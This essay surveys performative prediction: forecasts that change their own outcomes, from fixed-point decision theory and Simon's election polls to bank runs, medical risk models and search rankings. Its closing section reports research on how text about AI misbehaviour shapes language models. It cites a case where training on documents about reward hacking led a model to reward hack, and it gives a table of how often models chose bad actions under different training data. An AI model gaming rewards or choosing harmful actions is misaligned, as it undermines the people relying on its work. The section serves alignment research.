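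The robot can learn more easily about fixed points that Demski calls attractive, where nearby errors shrink. If a motor starts about 96% of the time when the robot gives that a probability of 0.9, the results favour hypotheses that push the probability up towards 1. Near a repulsive fixed point, errors grow, the results push the robot away, and hypotheses that locate the point correctly lose weight. Demski warns that this can lead the robot towards a terrible fixed point and away from a wonderful one.

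A commenter on the essay thinks that restricting the agent to attractive fixed points is good enough, and sketches how learning might work. An agent watches two systems, each of which can be in one of two positions. It can control one of them and the other behaves like a fair coin, but it doesn't know which is which. The system it controls responds to its probability x according to

f(x) = ½ + ½∛(2x − 1).

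If the agent starts with equal weight on both hypotheses, it can settle on a probability of about 0.68 that the first system will be in a given position. If it does control that system, the true probability is about 0.85. The results therefore favour the correct hypothesis, so the agent becomes more confident, which improves its control until both probabilities approach 1. With a cube in place of the cube root, the agent has only one fixed point, so it has no choice to make. This is a sketch of one simple case, not a general proof.

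Another commenter argues that the problem is no worse than ordinary ignorance, since nobody tries every bizarre action to see whether it would create a utopia. The commenter adds that an agent could explore different fixed points to learn more. Demski agrees that the situations are similar, but replies that exploration cannot confirm a fixed point the agent didn't already believe in unless the agent breaks the epistemic constraint. FixDT does not let an agent adopt a belief it expects to be false just to see what happens, as an experimenter might press a button.

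It can help to change the motor so that it shifts the robot's probabilities towards better results before acting on them, leaving only good actions as fixed points. But the motor would then need information about which results are good, and in the extreme it would be making the decisions. The robot could instead bias its own beliefs towards success, as in active inference, a theory in which agents act by predicting that they will get what they want. Demski objects that the resulting numbers would no longer be calibrated, and asks why they should still count as probabilities.

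### Agents that predict their own actions

Meulemans and colleagues give a more developed account of learning, although their agents don't choose beliefs for the benefits of holding them. The agents assign probabilities to whole "universes", each describing the agent, how it learns and everything around it. They update these probabilities by Bayes' rule as they observe events and their own actions, and use the resulting predictions to plan.

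The agents' predictions converge to the truth if each agent gives some positive probability to the actual universe, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This holds even if the environment is changing, for instance because other agents are also learning. But the condition is hard to meet, because the actual universe includes the agent itself and perhaps others that are predicting it. Meulemans and colleagues meet it for idealised agents by using a *reflective oracle*, a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that may consult the oracle. When a definite answer would make itself false, the oracle can answer at random, much as a forecaster can announce 0.5 to a box that responds gradually.

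Meulemans and colleagues prove that when several such agents interact, they converge to a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent's behaviour is approximately the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its actions correlate with those of others. Demski had suggested that two agents who each think their cooperation is linked could settle on a fixed point where both cooperate, but knew of no account of how they would learn to do so. The proof supplies some of that missing theory of learning.

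The new result does not guarantee cooperation either. The agents expect some similarity from the start, because their prior favours simple universes and a universe with similar agents takes less information to describe. But a weak correlation may not make cooperation worthwhile. The equilibrium is also "subjective", so agents can accurately predict what actually happens while being wrong about actions they never take. For example, an agent that never tries to start its motor can correctly predict that the motor will stay off, and still be wrong about what it could have done.

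## Publishing a forecast that is still true after people read it

A published forecast can change the outcome by influencing the people who read it. For much of the twentieth century, economists and philosophers disagreed about whether a forecaster could account for this influence and still be right. Two papers from 1954 gave an answer that most later work builds on, although the assumptions behind that answer are still open to question.

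### Morgenstern's regress

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could not forecast the economy. Many of his contemporaries hoped new statistical methods would do so, according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner. Morgenstern thought that any forecast published with enough authority would change what people did, and so change the outcome. He saw this as a problem for social forecasts in general, but not for forecasts of natural events.

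In the standard example, an economist forecasts a wheat surplus and a low price, farmers believe the forecast and plant something else, and the surplus never arrives. The economist could try to adjust the forecast for this reaction. Suppose that announcing a price of P dollars a bushel leads to an actual price of 11 − 1.2P. Announcing $4 leads to a price of $6.20. If the economist had announced $6.20 instead, farmers would have planted more and the price would have been $3.56. Announcing $3.56 would have led to $6.73. Each correction makes the forecast wrong again, and in this example the errors keep growing.

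Merton's 1948 essay added the opposite danger, that a false forecast can come true, with the example of a bank that fails because of a rumour. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that both reactions make theories hard to test, since a false prediction may succeed and a correct one may fail. Karl Popper, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), called a prediction's influence on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the legend, a prophecy that Oedipus would kill his father led his father to abandon him, so Oedipus did not recognise the man he later killed.

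Grunberg and Modigliani replied to Morgenstern in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) with an argument about market prices. Herbert Simon, who said he had learned of the problem from Friedrich Hayek, published a similar argument about elections in the same year. Both papers found that, under fairly mild conditions, there is a forecast that will be correct after it is published. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulty in social forecasting is making a correct private forecast.

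### Why a continuous reaction function has a fixed point

For a single probability, the proof can be drawn in a square. The horizontal axis shows the announced probability p, and the vertical axis shows the resulting probability f(p), both from 0 to 1. The two are equal along the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The graph of f starts on the left edge, at or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, at or below it. If the graph has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

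In algebra, let g(p) = f(p) − p, the amount by which the announcement turns out too low. Then

g(0) = f(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = f(1) − 1 ≤ 0.

If f has no jumps, neither does g, so g cannot go from above zero to below it without passing through zero. Where g(p) = 0, f(p) = p. The proof works whether people follow the forecast, defy it, or do some of each.

In an election with three candidates, a forecast consists of three shares that add up to 100%. The possible forecasts form a triangle, so the pencil argument no longer works. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon used a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer that covers any number of outcomes. It states that every continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set to itself (in finitely many dimensions) leaves at least one point where it was. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points, as a triangle does.

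Suppose, for example, that each of three candidates receives the share that the forecaster announced for the previous candidate on the list, and the first receives the share announced for the last. If the forecaster announces 50, 30 and 20 percent, the result is 20, 50 and 30. Announcing that result instead produces 30, 20 and 50, and announcing that produces 50, 30 and 20 again. Correcting the forecast this way never makes it accurate, but a forecast of one third for each candidate would be correct.

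The philosopher Roger Buck missed this distinction in his 1963 article "Reflexive Predictions". He took the theorem to mean that a forecaster who keeps correcting the forecast will eventually get it right, provided that the corrections converge. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake. Their theorem is about the existence of a correct announcement, which the forecaster could make at the first attempt. In the wheat example, the economist can find the correct price of $5 by solving P = 11 − 1.2P, even though Morgenstern's regress never reaches it.

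Brouwer's theorem does not determine how many fixed points there are. Oesterheld and colleagues note that there is exactly one if changing the announcement always changes the outcome by at most a fixed fraction (less than 1) of the change in the announcement. If there were two, moving the announcement from one to the other would move the outcome by the full distance between them, which contradicts the assumption.

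### Simon's election

Simon considered voters who react to a published poll. In *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*, Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues define the *bandwagon effect* as a shift of votes towards the leading party and the *underdog effect* as a shift towards a trailing party. They note that researchers disagree about how strong either effect is.

Suppose that a candidate in a two-way race would get 48% of the vote if nobody published a poll, and that votes move by 0.3 of the announced distance from 50%. If the pollster announces a share of a per cent, the candidate gets

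48 + 0.3(a − 50) with a bandwagon effect, or  
48 − 0.3(a − 50) with an underdog effect.

If the pollster announces the private figure of 48%, the result is 47.4% with a bandwagon effect and 48.6% with an underdog effect. To find the correct announcement, the pollster sets each formula equal to the announced figure, a. This gives 0.7a = 33 for the bandwagon effect, so a is about 47.1%, and 1.3a = 63 for the underdog effect, so a is about 48.5%. To be accurate, the pollster therefore has to announce a figure for the candidate that is lower than the private one when voters like winners, and higher when they sympathise with losers.

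The candidate loses in both cases. With the bandwagon effect, the pollster could make the candidate win by announcing 57%, which would produce a vote of 50.1%. But everyone would see that the poll was almost seven points too high. As long as the reaction is this weak, a pollster who wants to be accurate cannot change who wins.

A much stronger reaction removes this protection. If the vote shifted by 1.5 times the gap between the forecast and 50%, announcing 54% would produce a vote of 48 + 1.5 × 4 = 54%. The pollster could then correctly forecast a victory for a candidate who had 48% support before the announcement. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would also be correct, because the reaction would push the vote share as low or as high as it can go.

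### A bank run with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues' newspaper faces this kind of choice when it publishes the probability of a bank run. Their reaction function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The last part is zero at the three fixed points, 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows the effect of announcing a probability 0.05 above each one.

| Fixed point | Slope | Announced probability | Resulting probability | Distance of result from fixed point |
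|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.125 | 0.025 |
| 0.6 | 1.225 | 0.65 | 0.660 | 0.060 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.928 | 0.028 |

Only the forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 survive a small error. If the newspaper announces 0.65 and keeps publishing the corrected figure, the risk climbs towards 0.9. If it starts at 0.55 instead, the risk falls towards 0.1. (Repeated corrections of this kind resemble the retraining of a machine-learning model.)

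The forecast at 0.6 is unstable, but this does not make it inaccurate. Announcing 0.65 gives a risk of 0.660, an error of 0.01, whereas announcing 0.15 gives an error of 0.025. With this function, no announcement between 0.1 and 0.9 is wrong by more than 0.054. The newspaper could publish almost any probability and be nearly right, and comparing its past forecasts with later bank runs would reveal little error.

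Of a hundred banks in this position, about ten would suffer a run if the newspaper published 0.1, and about ninety if it published 0.9, so the newspaper's choice helps decide whether the bank fails. Both forecasts are honest and reliable. Learning more about the bank or its depositors would not help the newspaper choose between them, because it already knows f exactly. Heitzig therefore sees the existence of several correct forecasts as a more serious problem than whether one exists at all.

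Oesterheld and colleagues still treat fixed points as a standard of honesty, because readers can't conclude anything useful from a forecast if the true probability could be far above or below it. But they don't think being a fixed point is enough, and suggest that one could limit such forecasts to cases with a single, desirable fixed point.

### Whole votes and sudden jumps

In 1982, the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon should not have used continuous variables. Voters come in whole numbers, so the actual graph of f is a set of separate dots, which can lie on both sides of the diagonal without any of them falling on it. Simon published a reply in the journal *Inquiry* the same year and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In 1998, the cosmologist John Barrow repeated the objection in a letter to a newspaper, writing that Brouwer's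 theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

The objection is correct about exact forecasts, but restricting votes to whole numbers introduces little error by itself. Suppose that raising the announced count for a candidate by one vote never changes the result by more than one vote. As the announced count rises from zero to all of the votes, at some step it must go from being too low (or right) to being too high (or right). The difference between announcement and result changes by at most two votes at that step, so one of the two neighbouring announcements is right to within one vote, which is accurate enough for any pollster.

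The objection also does not apply to probabilities. The probability of a bank run can change smoothly with the forecast, even though the run itself either happens or does not.

Jumps are a more serious problem. Suppose that a candidate gets 46% of the vote if the poll shows 50% or more, because supporters stay at home, and 52% if it shows less, because they turn out in force. Whichever candidate the poll shows ahead then loses, and the published figure is always more than two points off.

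*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can handle jumps in the reaction by choosing announcements partly at random. In a long series of such elections, the pollster could announce 49.9% two thirds of the time and 50.1% the rest of the time. The average result is then 50%, which matches both forecasts when they are rounded to the nearest per cent. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always pass a chosen set of statistical tests, such as this comparison of rounded forecasts with average results, up to a small error, by learning from earlier announcements and their results. This holds even if the reaction is discontinuous and the forecaster does not know it beforehand.

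Passing the tests does not make the forecasts useful. In this example, every poll predicts the wrong winner. Perdomo also shows that such forecasts can match the results on average yet explain none of the variation in those results, even where other forecasts would have done much better.

Simon claimed to prove what Popper and MacKay seemed to have ruled out, but he and MacKay were asking for different things. Simon wanted a prediction that would be true once published, while MacKay wanted one that would be true whether or not people believed it. The forecast of 47.1% meets Simon's requirement but not MacKay's, because the candidate would get 48% if nobody believed it. Barrow had instead hoped that the objection about discrete choices would explain the apparent contradiction.

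Simon's other critics doubted that mathematics could settle the question. Aubert rejected the idea that a purely mathematical argument can establish facts, even facts about what is possible, and added that people already knew from experience that published election forecasts can be right. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) argues that Simon's proof rests mainly on a sociological assumption. This criticism is fair, because the theorem shows what follows if people's reactions have no jumps, and only evidence about people can show whether that is true. The article also objects to treating reactions to social knowledge as an odd disturbance, since people in any society have and use knowledge about that society.

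### Knowing the reaction and being believed

Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera points out that in Grunberg and Modigliani's model, this requires knowing every equation that describes the market, including how much suppliers will believe the forecast. The correct forecast depends on that degree of belief. If half the voters in Simon's election ignore polls, votes move by 0.15 of the announced distance instead of 0.3, and the pollster's adjusted forecast of 47.1% produces a vote of 47.6%.

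Readers may also discount a forecast because they know the forecaster has adjusted it. Suppose voters work out the private figure of 48% and react to that, whatever the pollster announces. With the bandwagon effect, the candidate gets 47.4%, so a forecast of 47.1% is wrong. A pollster who foresees this can announce 47.4% and be right. Discounting is therefore part of f, and it does not rule out a correct forecast unless it makes the reaction jump. But the pollster must then know both how people respond to polls and how they think polls are made. If readers take a self-consistent forecast at face value, they have no reason to regret it, because the forecast will be right.

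Small mistakes by the forecaster can also have lasting effects. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 model by Rothschild of a farm market in which prices swing up and down because farmers plant long before they sell. The swings die out if the public forecast is perfect and the market is stable enough, but the price never reaches equilibrium if the forecast is imperfect.

Palacio-Vera finds that the forecaster's task depends on who is reacting. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a busy road, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. In his model, both revise their expectations after a forecast error, and if there are enough hermits, these revisions lead back to a stable outcome. A forecaster who can predict that outcome privately can then publish it, even without knowing how many people believe forecasts. Among trackers,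 the outcome depends on what people expect, so the forecaster needs credibility most. If everyone believes the forecaster, a published forecast can be correct even where a correct private one is impossible.

Even a fully believed forecast may have no correct value. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that when people trade under uncertainty and use a public prediction, a statistically correct prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This limits how far Grunberg and Modigliani's conclusion extends beyond the market they modelled.

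### Which predictions count as reflexive

Philosophers have mostly asked which predictions count as self-fulfilling. Self-consistency is not enough, since a forecast about a comet is also self-consistent but has no effect on the comet. A commenter on the essay *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points* suggests reserving "self-fulfilling prophecy" for cases with at least two possible fixed points. The bank run would then qualify, but Simon's election with a weak bandwagon effect would not, even though the poll changes votes.

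Buck set four conditions for a *reflexive* prediction. Whether the prediction is true must depend on whether it is published. People must need the publication to form the beliefs they act on. They must believe the prediction and act on it, or be ready to do so if they hear it. Finally, something about the publication or its effects must be abnormal or unexpected. Because of this last condition, a pollster who explains the whole adjustment to the voters may not be making a reflexive prediction.

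Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, compares Buck's definition with Romanos's more popular 1973 definition, which requires only that the way someone words or spreads a prediction helps to make it true or false. Kopec later weakened this further, requiring only that publication change the *probability* of the event. In Simon's election, "The candidate will lose" is true whether or not the pollster publishes it, so it is not reflexive for Buck or Romanos, but it is for Kopec if publishing it makes defeat more likely.

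Harel thinks the popular definition is too broad. Suppose a scholar predicts how many articles a group of journals will publish next year, and the prediction would have been one too high. The scholar then publishes it as an article in one of those journals, which makes it correct even though nobody reacted to what it said. Harel therefore requires agents who believe a prediction and change their behaviour because of it. He suggests that these agents could be non-human, such as rational aliens or advanced AI systems. Buck had limited his definition to social actors, which Harel considers unfair to philosophers who think that reflexive predictions also occur outside human affairs. One of them, Adolf Grünbaum, gave the example of a missile that changes course and hits its target after a computer predicts that it will miss.

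Harel also wants a definition that scientists can apply to data. Buck's definition requires them to know what would have happened if nobody had published the prediction, which they cannot observe. Harel instead compares two predictions that the same theory makes about the same quantity at different times. The theory is self-defeating if the earlier prediction was true and the later one was false because people believed it and reacted. An economist could check whether a theory of wheat prices was accurate before farmers started reading its forecasts.

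Such a comparison is useful, but the weather or the cost of fuel may also have changed between the two harvests. To show that the farmers' reaction was enough to make the later prediction false, as Harel requires, the economist still has to work out what the price would have been if they had not reacted.

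## Finding out how much a forecast changes its outcome

In practice, a list of past forecasts and outcomes is not enough to estimate the reaction function. A forecast may have come true because it predicted what would have happened anyway, or because it caused the outcome. A forecaster can pass every calibration test while influencing the outcomes.

### Two explanations for the same record

Suppose the bridge forecaster publishes 0.6 every year, and six appeals in ten succeed. This result fits both the reaction function f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p and the constant function f(p) = 0.6, which would hold if nobody read the forecasts. Both functions give 0.6 when p = 0.6, the only forecast the forecaster has tried.

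Publishing different forecasts does not reveal their effect if the forecaster picks them by a fixed rule. Let x be the share of an appeal's target that donors have pledged in advance, and suppose the forecaster always publishes p = x as the chance of success. If the true chance is 0.5x + 0.5p, the forecast strongly affects the outcome. If the true chance is x, the forecast has no effect. Because p = x, appeals succeed with probability x in both cases, so no number of appeals would show which case is true.

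Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version of this. They want to estimate

E[Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)],

the average outcome Y for people with features x if someone sets the prediction about them to ŷ. This is a reaction function that can differ from one kind of person to another. If a fixed rule turns features into predictions, no amount of data determines this function without further assumptions. Researchers also need a record of the predictions themselves, and ordinary training data contains only features and outcomes.

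Suppose a bank charges more interest to people it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. A model trained on the bank's records will include the effect of the old predictions, so it will go wrong once the bank adopts different ones. If raising a prediction by some amount raises the probability of default by α times that amount, the model's average squared error grows by α² times the average squared difference between the old and new predictions. With α = 0.5 and predictions that differ by 0.2, the increase is 0.01, the same as the average squared error from misestimating every borrower's risk by 0.1.

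### Varying the forecast

Choosing at random who sees a forecast separates the forecast's effect from other causes. A school district could draw lots and give half its schools the predictions of which pupils will drop out. Because the draw doesn't depend on anything about the schools, if dropout rates later differ by more than chance would explain, the predictions caused the difference. This assumes that the other schools neither see the predictions nor react to what the first group does. A similar trial would fail for a newspaper's forecast of a bank run, because depositors who never read it can still see the queue at the bank. The district would also learn only how giving these predictions differs from giving none, not what effect different predictions would have had.

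Randomly varying the forecast itself reveals more of the reaction function. Suppose the bridge forecaster tosses a coin to decide whether to publish 0.5 or 0.7. With the reaction function above, 55% of appeals succeed after the low forecast and 65% after the high one. The success rate rises by 0.10 when the forecast rises by 0.20, so the slope is 0.5. However, the forecaster would need about 370 appeals for each forecast to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, and few towns build that many bridges.

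The precision matters because estimating the reaction from samples introduces its own error, as *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out. If the forecaster gets the 0.3 right but estimates the slope as 0.4, the self-consistent forecast appears to be 0.5 instead of 0.6. If the forecaster estimates the slope as 0.6, it appears to be 0.75.

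Randomising predictions also has practical problems. A lender would have to assign interest rates by chance, which regulators would not accept. Some systems already add noise to their output to protect privacy, and researchers can use that noise, but they learn only about predictions that it could have produced for a given person. They also have to assume that people react to a randomised number as they would to an ordinary one, whereas townspeople who knew about the coin might ignore both forecasts.

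An existing threshold can substitute for random assignment. If a school helps every pupil with a predicted dropout risk above 50%, a pupil at 51% gets help and a very similar pupil at 49% does not. Researchers can estimate the effect of the help by comparing pupils on either side of the threshold. This method, called *regression discontinuity*, assumes that everything else relevant changes smoothly across the threshold, and its estimate applies only to pupils near it. If an outage or a faulty forecast interrupts publication, researchers can also compare outcomes before and during the interruption, provided that nothing else affecting those outcomes changed at the same time.

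Without any of these, researchers have to make assumptions about the shape of the relationship. Suppose the outcome rises in a straight line with x, apart from the effect of the prediction, and the prediction is a curved function of x. Then any curve in the outcomes must come from the prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that this is enough to identify a linear effect. But if the direct relationship is also curved, the researcher will mistake that curve for an effect of the prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested the approach on census income data with simulated reactions. Using the recorded prediction as an input improved the results when there was randomness, a discrete prediction or a sufficiently complicated model, and made them worse when all three were absent.

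### Election forecasts and turnout

Political scientists have long argued that people are more likely to vote when they think their vote might matter. In a standard model from 1968, someone votes if P × B + D > C, where P is the perceived probability of casting the decisive vote, B is the benefit of winning, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty and C is the time, effort and expense of voting. A forecast that makes the result look settled lowers P.

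Forecasts that give a probability of winning can make a close race look settled. In *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout* (2020), the statistician Andrew Gelman gives the example of a candidate polling at 52% with a standard error of 2 points. Reporters would once have called this a statistical tie, but the same figures give the candidate an 84% chance of winning the popular vote.

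*Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) tested the effect of this format in two experiments. In a survey experiment with 4,151 members of a Pew Research Center panel, some people saw a candidate's probability of winning and others saw an equivalent vote share with a margin of error. According to a summary on Messing's website, those who saw the probability were much more certain who would win. About one person in ten mistook the probability for a share of the vote.

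The other experiment was a game that simulated elections and made voting costly. Players voted less as the forecast chance of winning moved away from 50:50, while forecasts of vote share had no similar detectable effect. Random assignment makes this good evidence about the game. Applying the result to a real election requires assuming that voters who have heard months of news, and may feel a duty to vote, respond as the players did.

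Critics disputed that step. The forecaster Nate Silver objected that the experiment showed people to be underconfident when they saw probabilities, but Gelman found no support for this in the paper. Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar studies with Lucy Shen, agreed that probabilities lead to more extreme beliefs. But he and Shen found no significant effect on intention to vote in four studies totaling 854 people (p = 0.13), and neither did Westwood and colleagues in their large survey. One of the survey's researchers replied that 93% of respondents said they would vote, which left almost no room for an effect.

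Urminsky also pointed out that the format distorts beliefs most in lopsided races, where a few abstentions cannot change the winner. But a small effect could matter in a close race. Gelman supposes that people who follow these forecasts make up a tenth of the electorate, that two thirds of them are Democrats, and that they are 5% less likely to vote. The Democrats' margin would then shrink by about a sixth of a percentage point. He concludes that he does not know whether forecasts can swing an election.

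Evidence from real elections mostly concerns exit polls, which leave much less doubt about the winner than a forecast does. Westwood and colleagues cite a 2015 study of a change in French voting arrangements. It found that turnout was 12 percentage points lower in overseas territories that voted after exit polls were released. Early television announcements of American results had smaller effects on West Coast turnout. These comparisons assume that turnout would otherwise have followed the same pattern.

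They also describe an accidental experiment on betting. On election night in 2018, an error in the live forecast on Silver's website, FiveThirtyEight, briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and government bond yields rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. Little other news was breaking at the time. But the forecast went wrong because it relied on partial vote counts, and traders may have misread those counts independently of the forecast.

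Whether a forecast that lowers turnout is self-defeating depends on whose supporters stay at home. Westwood and colleagues argue that turnout falls more among supporters of the candidate who is ahead, which would make a confident forecast partly self-defeating.

### Teachers' expectations

Teachers who expect a pupil to do well are often right, but they may have recognised the pupil's ability or helped to create it. In 1968 Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson reported an experiment designed to distinguish these explanations. They told teachers that certain pupils were about to make unusual intellectual progress, but had picked the names at random, so the teachers' new expectations could not reflect anything real about those pupils. If the named pupils then gained more than the others, the expectations had caused it, provided that the teachers believed what they were told.

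Rosenthal and Jacobson reported that the named pupils gained more. In reviews published between 1978 and 2009, estimates of the average size of such effects ranged from 0.11 to 0.70 standard deviations, partly because the reviews covered different kinds of experiment.

Other researchers have followed ordinary classrooms without planting false expectations. *Teacher Expectations*, a chapter by the psychologist Lee Jussim, lists every such quantitative study he knows of. The effects range from 0 to 0.4, and most are between 0.1 and 0.2. If these are correlations, expectations typically account for about 1 to 4% of the variation in pupils' results. Even this may be too high. Researchers can adjust for earlier test scores, but if a teacher noticed something the tests missed, the teacher's insight will be counted as influence.

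Jussim and Harber (2005), in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, reviewed 35 years of research and concluded that self-fulfilling prophecies do occur in classrooms but are typically small. The effects do not add up much from one teacher or year to the next, and may fade instead. Teachers' expectations may predict pupils' results more because they are accurate than because they are self-fulfilling. The effects may be powerful for pupils from stigmatised groups, which an average over all pupils would hide. Jussim and Harber found it unclear whether expectations affect intelligence, as Rosenthal and Jacobson had claimed, and whether they do more harm than good overall.

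### Forecasts of death and of readmission

In medicine, a forecast usually affects the patient through a doctor's decision. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two contrasting examples. Doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment because a model forecasts that the patient will probably die, and the patient then dies. If a model forecasts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, staff may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return. The paper does not measure how often either happens.

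An invented example shows why the first kind is dangerous. Suppose 100 patients have the same severe injury, and 40 of them would survive with full treatment. A model gives each of them a 90% risk of death. The doctors withdraw treatment whenever the risk is above 80%, and 95 of the patients die. Compared with the actual deaths, the model's forecast looks only slightly too optimistic, although 35 of the patients who died would have lived with full treatment. If the model had given the correct risk under treatment, 60%, the doctors would have continued treatment, 60 patients would have died, and that forecast would also have matched the outcome.

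Van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) examine models of this type, which are accurate and still do harm. Better statistics on accuracy would not identify these models. When doctors always follow the forecast, high-risk patients never get full treatment, so the hospital has no data on how they would fare with it. Getting that data would require hiding the forecast from some doctors at random, or finding hospitals that continue treatment whatever the forecast. If the forecast affects patients only through the doctor's decision, chance variation in those decisions would also provide it, but such variation is rare because doctors withdraw care from patients who look worse to them.

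A useful model can look inaccurate because its forecasts help prevent what they predict. If a model gives each of 100 discharged patients a 60% risk of returning, and the hospital responds with follow-up calls that cut returns to 20, the forecast appears three times too high. Some American school districts predict which pupils may not graduate in order to help them, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that an effective warning system should prevent some of the outcomes it predicts. A district that judged its system only by accuracy might abandon one that was helping pupils graduate.

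### Search rankings and performative power

A search engine's ranking is in effect a forecast of which results people will want, and it also influences what they click. Because the engine answers many separate queries, researchers can randomise on a scale that is impossible for elections. Hardt and colleagues proposed a general measure of such influence in *Performative Power* (2022). For a platform that currently takes action a₀ and could take any action a in a set A, performative power is

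PP = max over a in A of the average of |z(a₀) − z(a)|,

where z is an outcome for one user or one query, and the average covers the whole population. (The formal definition uses a supremum, which also covers sets with no largest value.) In words, it is the largest average change in people's outcomes that the platform could cause by acting differently. The number depends on which actions and outcomes the investigator chooses.

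Hardt and colleagues took their first estimate from someone else's earlier, non-experimental analysis of search advertising data. Moving an advertisement from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, an increase of 21% over the second slot's average.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) ran a randomised experiment on ordinary search results. Their browser extension hid each results page for about 40 milliseconds, too briefly for users to notice, while it rearranged the page at random. Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 volunteers made 45,625 usable clicks, almost all on Google.

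When the extension left the page unchanged, the top result received 43% of clicks. Swapping it with the second result cut its share to 24%, a loss of 19 percentage points. Swapping it with the third cut its share by 27 points. So if z is 1 when a user clicks the result that Google ranked first and 0 otherwise, Google's performative power over these searches is at least 0.27. On pages with a shopping box, which made up only 3.2% of the data, advertisements, boxes and a one-place demotion together reduced the top result's clicks by 66%.

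Whichever result the extension put first got the most clicks on average, so each ranking would have looked correct to an engineer who checked only the clicks. But Google's original first result got more clicks in the top position than the second or third result did when moved there, so users were also responding to relevance.

The estimate assumes that rearranging one page does not affect how a person uses the next. But noticeably poor results could make people distrust the search engine, and the European Commission had to stop an earlier experiment on Bing after a week because users were sensitive to the worse results. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore made only small changes, discarded the data from each person's first four days and kept the same arrangement when someone repeated a search. Their volunteers were personal contacts, not a representative sample, but the Commission had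 found an effect of similar size in British data, so the result is less likely to be peculiar to this group. The figures for Bing are much less certain because they come from about 600 searches.

The Commission's interest came from its case against Google for favouring its own shopping service. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how their result could apply. If a rival gets 80% of its visitors from Google, and 70% of those arrive when it ranks first or second, an average loss of about 53% of clicks in those positions would reduce its total traffic by 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53, or about 30%. A regulator can use this calculation to estimate how much traffic a rival loses from a change in clicks.

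### Text about AI misbehaviour

Large language models learn from text that includes many discussions of AI systems deceiving people or seeking power. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a model could learn from such text that powerful AI systems tend to misbehave, and then misbehave itself. It cites an experiment in which training a model on documents *about* reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the intended task) led the model to reward hack. One remedy it suggests is removing pessimistic text about AI from the training data.

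In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly by training models on text that differed mainly in its coverage of AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus an extra 1% of artificial documents about AI systems in difficult situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

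The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it to choose between a good and a bad action in 4,174 scenarios. The artificial documents covered situations similar to 2,671 of these scenarios. The rest tested whether the effect carried over to new situations.

| Training text | Bad choices, situations in the documents | Bad choices, new situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
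| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad AI behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good AI behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that stories of good behaviour help is much stronger than the evidence that those of bad behaviour harm. Adding bad examples raised the rate of bad choices by six points, to 51%, in familiar situations and had no effect in new ones. Random guessing would score 50%, so the 51% need not mean that the model preferred the bad option. Removing the existing discussion had a larger effect, but the filter removed over 9% of the main training text, including neutral material, so it is hard to tell which of the removed text mattered.

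Developers normally train a model further to make it helpful and safe. After this training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. The model trained with bad examples also did better than the ordinary model at this stage. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away, although bad examples added only late in training had a lasting effect.

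This is close to an ideal experiment on a reaction function, since the researchers set the content of the text and observed what the model did. But they did only one training run for most conditions, and their error bars cover variation between question wordings, not between runs. Variation between runs could explain the six-point rise, though probably not the 36-point fall. The models were also far smaller than leading systems, and choosing between two answers in a quiz is very different from acting over hours with real tools.

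### Where good estimates are missing

The size of these effects seems to depend on how much other information people have. Few searchers know anything about a result before they see its rank, and the effect of ranking is large. The typical effect is small for pupils, who have abilities of their own and whose teachers see them every day. In elections, it is uncertain even whether a forecast widens or narrows the final margin.

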